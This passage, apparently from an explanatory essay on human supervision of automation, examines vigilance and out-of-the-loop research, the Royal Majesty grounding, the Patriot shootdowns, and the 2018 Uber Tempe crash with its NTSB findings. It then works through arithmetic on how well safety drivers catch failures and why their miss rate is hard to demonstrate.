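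So it would hardly be rational for this driver to look away for long. But the driver does not know the failure rate, and may have gone hundreds of hours without seeing the car fail to detect anyone. If they conclude that it never will, they take λ to be zero, and looking seems pointless. The calculation also leaves out the evidence that people cannot sustain such close attention for hours. An employer who relies on that attention has given the driver a task that is worth doing but that few people, if any, can do reliably.

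### The out-of-the-loop problem

A person who looks at the right moment may still respond poorly because they do not understand what they see. Someone who has only been watching may first have to work out what the system is doing and what to do next, which someone who has been operating it already knows. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. They varied how much control people kept, from making every decision themselves to letting the program decide. When the program failed and people had to carry on without it, those with poorer situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on) took longer to make decisions. People who had kept more control lost less of that awareness.

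The people under full automation could report the basic facts about as well as the others, but they were worse at saying what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. A person can therefore keep watching a display and still understand it less well. If that also holds in a car, a safety driver who is watching the road may need a moment to realise that the car should already have started braking.

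The problem does not appear every time people hand control to a machine. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 people do the joystick, fuel and gauge tasks by hand for ten minutes. They then automated one of the three for ten minutes and handed it back, and repeated this cycle four times. Performance did not drop significantly when people took the task back. However, the return to manual control was planned and people had stayed busy with the other two tasks, so this was a much easier test than an unannounced failure after an hour of watching.

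It also matters which part of the task the machine takes over. Mica Endsley and David Kaber compared many ways of dividing the work in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). People performed best in normal conditions when the computer carried out the actions, but they recovered worse when it then failed. When the computer chose between options, people reported a lower workload and had better situation awareness. So some forms of automation free people to follow what is happening, and less automation does not always mean more understanding.

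### Does more automation make failures worse?

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined data from 18 experiments and ranked each system by its degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it does more of the work at a given stage or takes over a later stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

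They found that with a higher degree of automation, people and machines performed better in routine operation, and people's workload tended to fall. But people had poorer situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing actions, so a display that highlights a possible pedestrian is safer in this respect than a car that decides by itself whether to brake.

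Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that this pattern holds in real control rooms. In a reply to Kaber, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind and not just in degree. A complex plant's behaviour emerges from many interacting parts, and nobody can predict it from a simple laboratory task. They therefore want researchers to base design principles on observations of complex work instead of deducing them from a general model.

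*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports a study of licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator that did not find the expected trade-off. Nuclear operators work in crews, know the plant well and have procedures for failures, any of which might protect them. But an experiment with few crews can miss a real effect, so this result does not prove that the trade-off never occurs in such settings.

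Wickens (2017) defends the model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. He accepts that it needs simplifying in some respects and elaborating in others, and argues that these changes could address some of Kaber's concerns about whether it helps designers.

The laboratory results are probably the better guide for a person monitoring a vehicle. A safety driver often works alone, has a few seconds to act, and has taking over as the main response. That is closer to the task of a student at a simulator than to that of a crew running a nuclear plant. This comparison covers only the form of the task, though, and none of the 18 experiments show how many collisions a particular driver would prevent.

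### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning and estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind or current. It sounded an alarm for about a second, then showed "DR" in small type. The autopilot did not detect the change and kept steering by the estimates.

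Over roughly 34 hours, the ship drifted about 17 nautical miles off course. At 22:25 on 10 June it ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost income came to about $7 million.

The officers checked the ship's position regularly, but they took it from the GPS receiver, so they were comparing the autopilot with the same wrong estimates it was steering by. They did not check the GPS against the ship's second, independent radio navigation system, which was working properly. On the last evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected one and assumed it was the right one, but it was about 15 miles from the buoy he was looking for. The second officer later told the captain that the ship had passed the next buoy, although he had not seen it.

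Rational sampling is a poor excuse here because the fault was visible for so long. The ship drifted by only about half a mile an hour, so comparing the two navigation systems once every four-hour watch would have revealed the error long before the ship was in danger. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 1997 that the officers had relied too much on the automated bridge. It also blamed the company for inadequate training and the system's designers for flaws in the equipment, which supports Moray and Inagaki's wider point about design.

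### The Patriot shootdowns

The crew of a US Army Patriot battery had far less time on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the sky and can fire on them automatically or with a person's approval. Near the Kuwaiti border, the system classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew queried the aircraft electronically, but its identification equipment was not working and did not reply. They fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

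According to the British inquiry into the first shootdown, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They saw the track and responded promptly but wrongly accepted the computer's classification, so the case shows automation bias more than complacency.

The US Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. That might suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same skies. An object on the screen was therefore far more likely to be friendly than hostile, and a crew in doubt had good reason to wait. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than identifying false alarms. If the crew had held their fire a little longer, the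 computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing.

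## How did Uber's test programme come to rest on one person's attention?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with a prototype automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car as its safety driver, a job Uber called "vehicle operator".

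The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for 20 months, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account. By the time of the crash, Vasquez was the only effective protection for a pedestrian whose path the software had misjudged. Uber had reached this arrangement through several separate decisions about software, brakes and staff, most of them made for understandable reasons.

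### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and the system reported no faults. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead, but misjudged where she was going.

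The software assigned each object it detected a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and used the class to help predict the object's path. It normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It had no such rule for "other" objects, so it treated them as stationary. The software also used an object's earlier positions, but whenever the class changed, it ignored those positions and treated the object as new.

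| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still, out of the car's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, out of the car's way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
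| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, out of the car's way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Two positions a second apart would have shown that Herzberg was walking across the road. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and went back to treating her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

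The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only from the pedestrian's observed movement, and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer right around an object it classified as stationary. By 1.2 seconds, Herzberg was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. The system now detected an emergency, but it delayed braking for a second without alerting Vasquez. When that second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. Vasquez turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after. The car had already slowed a little, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

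### Uber's rules for emergency braking

The system held back its brakes because Uber had designed it to suppress braking in an emergency for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

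Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake hard for a hazard that did not exist. This was a reasonable concern, since a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, other drivers rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the cars were driving themselves, although the NTSB does not say how many of these crashes followed sudden braking.

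If the hazard was still there after one second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it only sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even when braking hard would have made the collision less severe. The NTSB records no separate reason for this rule, which removed a chance of making a fatal impact survivable.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how these rules affected the impact speed. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph. But because of the limit on how fast braking could increase, the car needed 1.4 seconds to brake that hard, longer than it had before impact. If Uber had removed the one-second delay but kept this limit, the car would still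 have hit her at 31 to 35 mph.

So the delay by itself made little difference in this crash. The software had misjudged Herzberg's path for the previous four seconds, which mattered far more. At 5.2 seconds before the impact, the car was about 100 metres away and could have stopped in time by braking at about 2 metres per second squared, as gently as drivers brake at ordinary traffic lights.

### The missing safety layers

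The XC90 came from the factory with a system that warned the driver of an impending collision and braked if the driver did not respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The system would have sounded its warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even with no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

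Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the top speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the situation on a test track with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's system would probably have saved Herzberg or at least made the impact much less severe.

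Uber had arranged for Volvo's system to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The Volvo's brakes also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Uber and Volvo solved both problems within nine months of the crash. Switching off Volvo's system did not violate any federal safety standard, because the United States did not require cars to have automatic emergency braking.

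Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two employees to one in autumn 2017. Until then, one employee sat in the driver's seat and monitored the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Vasquez had begun her training as the second employee and switched to working alone on 25 October 2017.

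The second employee mainly took notes and so was not a full second monitor. But a colleague in the passenger seat might have noticed Herzberg, and would almost certainly have noticed a driver who kept looking at a phone. The remaining operator also sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet as part of her job.

Uber could check on operators who worked alone, because each car had a camera facing the driver. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the company's rule against using phones. Uber's policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle, but it dismissed only nine of them and retrained the other nine.

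Because supervisors did not check systematically, the real number of violations was probably higher. Uber should also have recognized from the 18 cases that operators were looking at their phones despite the rule. It then switched to one operator, which removed the colleague most likely to report a violation. Nobody reported Vasquez, and investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any recordings of her before the crash. She received a reward for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

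### Why nobody noticed the gap

Uber knew that pedestrians would cross where they were not supposed to. Its training course for operators lasted at least three weeks and included closed-track exercises with motorised dummies. Some of these exercises taught operators to look for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such people. Uber was therefore training operators for a hazard that its software was not designed to expect, and it had good reason to know about this vigilance dependency.

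Uber's procedure for keeping operators alert required them to hold their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake. They could drive for up to ten hours, with a compulsory break after at most four and a half hours and a recommended one after two and a half. These intervals are long for somebody watching for rare failures, given how early attention can decline, though they might suit an ordinary driver.

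The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for safety. An engineer who switched off Volvo's automatic braking, or a manager who removed the second employee, could assume that the operator was watching, and no department was responsible for asking what would happen if the remaining operator looked down.

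Uber's test record gave it little reason to question its reliance on operators' attention. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months or so before the crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In two others, the test car hit a bent post and a parked car, the latter after the operator had swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle. In the remaining two, pedestrians vandalised a stationary car. This record didn't show whether operators would notice a pedestrian whom the software had misjudged.

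Arizona also relied on the operator. An order that its governor signed on 1 March 2018 required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare in writing that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition. Companies that put a person inside did not have to make this declaration. The state effectively treated a person's presence as a safeguard, without checking whether the person could do the job.

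### What was the operator doing?

The car spent 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. The inward-facing camera showed Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Her longest glance down lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue. At 45 mph, a car travels more than 500 metres in that time.

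In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The final one began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it, so it covered nearly all the time in which she could have prevented the crash. She looked up before the system's alert sounded.

Vasquez's account with a video service was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green's critique of the official findings, reports another explanation, that she was using the messaging app Slack for work. Either activity would have taken her eyes off the road, but which one it was affects how much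 she was to blame.

The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had driven the route 73 times with the system in control, and her experience gave her little reason to expect it to fail to respond to a pedestrian. A decline in vigilance over time is not a good explanation for this crash, although she had been driving for about 45 minutes, alone and at night, which is long enough for one to occur. She had put the phone in place before the drive and was looking down from early in the trip. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

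### Would an attentive driver have stopped?

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The shorter time allows for the shape of the road. When the sensors first detected her, the car was coming out of a bend near an overpass, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before the impact, when it was about 74 metres away and Herzberg had just stepped into the lane to its left. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time.

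This estimate is slightly cautious. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before the impact. But a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a constant speed. Full braking from about 1.5 seconds before the impact would therefore probably have been enough, so an attentive driver would have had about 2.4 seconds on the straight section.

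Green, who has worked as an expert witness, doubts that most drivers would have used this time to avoid Herzberg. She wore dark clothes, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and she was crossing at night where drivers would not expect anyone. Long hours of passive monitoring would have slowed an operator's response further. He concludes that very few people supervising such a car would have avoided her even if they had been watching the road, and that Vasquez's looking away had "no effect on the outcome".

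Part of this criticism is fair. To test visibility, the police had an officer drive towards a colleague dressed like Herzberg. The officer could see her from about 194 metres, but was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian. Such a test can show that Herzberg was visible, but not how quickly an ordinary driver would have noticed her.

But Green's conclusion is too strong. A driver who noticed Herzberg too late to stop could still have hit her much more slowly. Full braking from one second before the impact would have reduced the car's speed from 39 mph to between 13 and 24 mph, depending on how quickly the brakes took hold. Vasquez's glance made no difference only if an attentive operator would also have done nothing useful until the last second. Some operators might have reacted that late, but it is hard to believe that nearly all would have.

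### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph instead of 45. By then it had reversed most of the decisions that had left Vasquez as the only effective protection.

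| Before the crash | Uber's reason | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's warning and automatic braking off during automated driving | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | Both stay on; Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which command has priority |
| One-second delay before emergency braking | Fear of false alarms | No delay, and braking can increase four times as fast |
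| No hard braking if a collision was unavoidable | No separate reason recorded | Hard braking to reduce the impact |
| Earlier positions ignored after a change of class | No reason recorded | Earlier positions kept, and the software considers that a pedestrian may cross anywhere |
| One operator in the car | More test cars on the road | Two operators |
| Camera recordings rarely reviewed | No reason recorded | A new camera sounds a chime after several seconds of looking away and alerts a supervisor |

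Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a mandatory break after two. It gave operators more training and set up a separate safety department under a manager with long experience in the field. Any employee could now report a concern and ask the company to suspend testing.

When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its newer software, the system recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked early enough to avoid her. The result is encouraging but weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because Uber ran the test itself and already knew which situation the software would face.

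The changes that did not depend on attention were probably the most valuable. Volvo's brakes could now act even when both operators were looking elsewhere. The lower speed also helped, because a car at 25 mph needs about a third of the distance to stop that it needs at 44 mph. Uber said that removing the braking delay had not led to more false alarms at 25 mph, but that result may not hold at 45 mph.

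### Cause and blame

The NTSB's three members all agreed that the "probable cause" was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. They also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, which drugs may have influenced, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

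The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on Uber. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

Green argues that the NTSB's official finding contradicts its own analysis. The NTSB wrote that "humans are very poor at" monitoring automation for failures, and it found that Uber had given Vasquez that task without adequate countermeasures. Yet it named her as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor.

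He answers that safety agencies tend to name whatever happened last as the probable cause, and that this is usually something a person did. He cites Holden's 2009 review of 27 NTSB accident investigations, in 26 of which the board gave human behaviour as a cause. He adds that the NTSB did not apply this rule consistently. Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure also came immediately before the impact, but the board called the first a contributing factor and did not list the second.

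The NTSB could reply that it does not assign blame and that federal rules define its investigations as fact-finding. It also formally found that Uber had failed to manage the risk from the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. But few readers will know that "probable cause" has a special meaning, and most will take it to mean that the crash was mainly Vasquez's fault.

If Vasquez had been looking at the road and her mind had wandered, it would make little sense to say that people cannot do this job and then name her failure to do it as the cause, because nobody can prevent every lapse. But she could have left her phone in her bag. Uber's rules prohibited using it, and Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, noted in a separate statement that she knew this.

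Green's argument is also weaker when he says the system should have asked Vasquez to take over in good time. He describes the car as Level 3, which allows the person to wait for such a request. But the NTSB regarded the intended design as Level 4. Uber's instructions also required its operators to monitor the road without waiting for an alert, so Vasquez had no reason to think the car would always warn her.

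Even so, Uber could have predicted Vasquez's choice, because it had already caught 18 operators doing much the same. It could have addressed the problem for every operator at once by reviewing recordings or keeping a second person in the car. Replacing Vasquez with someone more conscientious would have reduced the risk on her shifts but left the next operator as the only effective protection. It is therefore fair to hold her responsible for watching her phone, and Uber responsible for a test programme in which watching a phone could so easily lead to a death.

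The NTSB's recommendations fit this view better than its statement of probable cause does. It addressed all six to organisations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state officials and one to Uber.

### The prosecution and the "moral crumple zone"

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019, prosecutors in Arizona said Uber was not criminally liable. They originally charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least one year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under her plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour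 if she completed her probation.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016) described this kind of outcome two years before the crash. Elish studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems, and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In her analogy, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which "protects the integrity of the technological system". MIT Technology Review applied the idea to the Tempe crash, noting that the blame in headlines shifted from Uber to the driver within days.

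The idea fits the criminal case well. Vasquez had no say in how the software predicted a pedestrian's path, whether Volvo's automatic braking was on or how many people sat in the car, yet she was the only person the state prosecuted. The idea fits less well in two other respects. Vasquez could have braked or steered at any moment, so she had more control over the immediate danger than Elish's account would suggest. Uber was also blamed, since it had to stop testing and the NTSB criticised it severely in public.

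Prosecuting the operator also has an uncertain effect on safety. It may persuade some safety drivers to put their phones away, but it cannot prevent the other lapses people have when they watch a machine that seldom fails. A company that expects its operator to take the blame plausibly has less reason to install better brakes, though the Tempe case does not prove this, because Uber made its changes long before Vasquez's plea.

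### What happened to the recommendations

The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require a safety report from every company that tests automated vehicles on public roads. It also wanted NHTSA to evaluate the reports and check that each company had a way to keep its operators attentive. Such reports were voluntary, and only 16 companies had submitted one by 2019, although 62 had permission to test in California alone.

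NHTSA promised to consider the recommendations carefully and added, in a reply quoted by Insurance Journal, that every vehicle on the road "today require[s] a fully attentive operator at all times". This correctly described drivers' duties but did not address the NTSB's concern that attentive operators are hard to guarantee. Jennifer Homendy, an NTSB board member, accused NHTSA of putting technology before saving lives. Some critics questioned why one death had received so much attention when drivers in the United States killed almost 6,300 pedestrians in 2018. The comparison shows that test cars played a small part in road deaths, but not how dangerous they were per mile.

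The NTSB also recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing. Each application would have to include a plan for managing inattentive operators and preventing crashes, and a group of experts would review it. In November 2019, Arizona still had no such process, so another company could have tested there the way Uber had.

Other states had gone further. California required a permit and specialised training for operators. Pennsylvania issued guidance in July 2018 that drew heavily on the lessons of Tempe. Under it, companies testing at more than 25 mph with a person in the car had to use a second operator or give a single operator enhanced training. The Pennsylvania process was voluntary, but all six companies testing there had received permits. Nobody had studied whether either state's rules reduced crashes.

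The board asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to tell other states about the crash and encourage them to adopt similar reviews, and closed that recommendation in December 2020. In April 2024, after another developer had acquired the division, the board closed its recommendation that Uber finish building a formal safety management system. As of August 2026, the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* listed no closing date for any of the four recommendations to NHTSA and Arizona.

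## How much safety does a human monitor add?

Arizona accepted a person in the driver's seat as a safeguard without finding out how many crashes such a person prevents. That number depends on how often the car fails dangerously and how often the person catches the failure in time. Both rates are hard to measure, and the rate at which the person catches failures changes with how often the car fails.

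### A safety case for road testing

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed that companies write a safety case for the people who supervise their test cars. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for its intended use. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Beth Osyk wanted a credible case to establish that:

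1. The monitor is alert and can respond to a failure in time.
2. The monitor deals with the failure adequately.
3. The car fails in ways, and at a frequency, that a person can supervise.

A company can work on the first two through hiring, training and management, but the third depends on the car. If a prototype suddenly swerves into oncoming traffic, even an alert driver may be unable to correct it, whereas one that drifts slowly towards the kerb leaves plenty of time to react. How often the car fails also matters, though Koopman argues that fewer failures are not always better, because rarer failures make the monitor's job harder.

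### When a better car makes a more dangerous test

Koopman and Osyk treat the car and the monitor as one system. In its simplest form, their calculation is:

Accident rate = failure rate × probability that the monitor misses the failure

The formula counts only failures that would cause an accident if nobody intervened. A miss includes noticing too late or responding wrongly. The formula leaves out accidents that no monitor could prevent, such as many rear-end collisions, and accidents the monitor causes.

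The probability that a person misses a failure depends on how often the car fails, because someone who seldom sees it fail has less reason to watch it. Making the car fail half as often would halve the accidents only if that probability stayed the same.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An early prototype makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 miles. At an average of 25 mph, its monitor has to correct it about twice in an eight-hour shift, so they expect trouble and miss only one mistake in 10,000. The test produces one accident per million miles. Two years later, the car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, or about once in ten weeks of full-time driving. The monitor now misses one in 50, so the test produces one accident per 500,000 miles, twice the earlier rate, even though the car makes dangerous mistakes one-hundredth as often.

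The accident rate rises because the monitor has become 200 times more likely to miss a failure. If the monitor had missed one failure in 100, the rate would have stayed the same. In general, a test becomes more dangerous when the monitor's chance of missing a failure grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks.

It is uncertain whether real monitors get worse that quickly. Koopman illustrated the effect with hypothetical curves. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, also expected better automation to make drivers worse at stepping in, because they would follow the situation less closely and trust the car more. They argued for the direction of the effect but did not measure its size.

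The prevalence effect alone would probably not increase the total number of misses. When knives became ten times rarer, an ideal observer checking bags missed a larger share of them but fewer in total.

The test probably becomes more dangerous only if monitors stop looking at the road for much of the time. In the earlier calculation about glances, the best policy switches from constant checking to none once failures become rare enough. The probability of missing a failure then jumps from near zero to one, and the accident rate from near zero to the car's full failure rate. Real people don't switch so abruptly, but even a gradual decline in checking could outweigh an improvement in the software.

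### Five regions of maturity

Koopman divides a car's development into five regions, according to how often it fails and how well a person can supervise it.

| Region | How often the car fails | What this means for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every few seconds, in dangerous ways | The monitor should end the test, and the car should not be on public roads |
| 2 | Often enough that a failure in the next few seconds or minutes is likely | The monitor tends to stay attentive; the main risks are a poor response and eventual fatigue |
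| 3 | Infrequently | The monitor may lose focus, although failures are still common enough to make the test dangerous |
| 4 | Very infrequently, and the car detects most of its own failures | Even a fairly disengaged monitor may be good enough if the car gives sufficient warning |
| 5 | Almost never | The monitor is there in case this expectation turns out to be wrong |

He calls the third region the "valley of degraded supervision". Monitors may be even less reliable in the fourth and fifth regions, but the car needs them less there. The danger is greatest in the third region because the car still needs a monitor, who is no longer reliably attentive.

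The effect ends once the car on its own is about as safe as an ordinary driver. A probability cannot exceed one, so the accident rate in the formula cannot exceed the car's own failure rate, even if the monitor is asleep. RAND, an American research organisation, put the 2013 rate for human drivers in the United States at 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or about one injury per 1.3 million miles. A car whose failures would injure someone less often than that does not need a vigilant monitor to match human drivers on injuries.

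The cars in the example are far from this point. If the second car improves again and fails once in 100,000 miles, while its monitor misses one failure in ten, the accident rate returns to one per million miles. That was the rate when the car failed 1,000 times as often.

Koopman therefore warns companies not to relax supervision as their software improves. In the third region, they need to supervise their monitors more strictly and revise the safety case as the failure rate changes. Uber relaxed supervision when it removed the second employee from its cars, although not because its software had matured.

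### How long can a monitor look away?

A monitor's chance of missing a hazard depends on how long each glance away from the road lasts, as well as on the total time spent looking away. Suppose a monitor looks away for a third of the time, about as much as Rafaela Vasquez did in Tempe, and each hazard leaves three seconds in which looking up will prevent an accident. The monitor misses a hazard only if all three seconds fall within one glance away.

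If each glance away lasts five seconds, the monitor misses any hazard that begins in the first two seconds of a glance. That is two-fifths of the hazards that begin during a glance, and about 13 percent (2/5 × 1/3) of all hazards. If each glance away lasts two seconds, the monitor misses none, because there is always at least one second left when they look up.

More generally, let *a* be the share of time spent looking away, *g* the length of each glance and *w* the time in which looking up is soon enough. If *g* is greater than *w*:

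Miss probability = *a* × (1 − *w*/*g*)

If *g* is no greater than *w*, the miss probability is zero. A monitor who looks away for ten seconds at a time would miss 23 percent of hazards. This figure approaches one-third as the glances away get longer, even though the total time spent looking away stays the same. With five-second glances and one failure per 10,000 miles, the test would have one accident every 75,000 miles.

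The result depends heavily on how quickly the monitor reacts after looking up. If the three seconds must also include 1.5 seconds to recognise the hazard and respond, *w* falls to 1.5 seconds. A monitor who glances away for two seconds at a time then misses about 8 percent of hazards, and one who glances away for five seconds at a time misses about 23 percent.

The calculation assumes that hazards begin at random moments and that anyone who looks at the road notices them. Monitors who look away only when traffic seems safe might do better than calculated, unless the car tends to fail where nobody expects trouble. Monitors who daydream while facing the road will do worse.

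### Why is the miss rate hard to prove?

Suppose a company wants to show that its monitors miss fewer than 1 percent of dangerous failures. If they missed 1 percent, their chance of catching *n* failures in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at *n* = 299. The monitors must therefore catch about 300 failures in a row before the company can claim a miss rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

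As Zhao and colleagues explain for failure rates, 95 percent confidence means that a system worse than the claimed limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the claim is true.

At one failure per 10,000 miles, 300 failures take 3 million miles. One person driving full-time at 25 mph would need about 60 years. A fleet could do it much sooner, but 3 million miles is still a lot compared with the testing that companies do. According to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), all the companies testing in California drove a combined 3.9 million miles with a safety driver in the year to November 2024. If the monitors missed one failure, which might kill someone, a company would need about 470 failures, or 4.7 million miles, to make the same claim.

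A fleet's result is an average, so a few of its monitors could still miss far more than 1 percent. The software will also change several times over 3 million miles. Each change can alter how often the car fails and what its failures look like, and both affect how well people catch them. Zhao and colleagues add that an update can make a system less reliable even when its reliability is improving over the long term.

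A company could instead stage failures in a simulator or on a closed track, and collect 300 of them in a few weeks. But someone who faces a failure every ten minutes will expect the next one, unlike a monitor who waits ten weeks between failures. The miss probability depends on the failure rate, so the company would be measuring that probability at the wrong rate. Staged failures can show whether a monitor knows how to respond, but provide much less evidence about whether the monitor will be watching.

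The failure rate is also difficult to establish. California has required companies to report disengagements, which occur when a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog found that Nuro, a developer of automated vehicles, reported 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025. That was one every 646 miles, compared with one every 2,044 miles in 2024. Drivers take over for many reasons, so the increase does not show that Nuro's cars became three times as dangerous.

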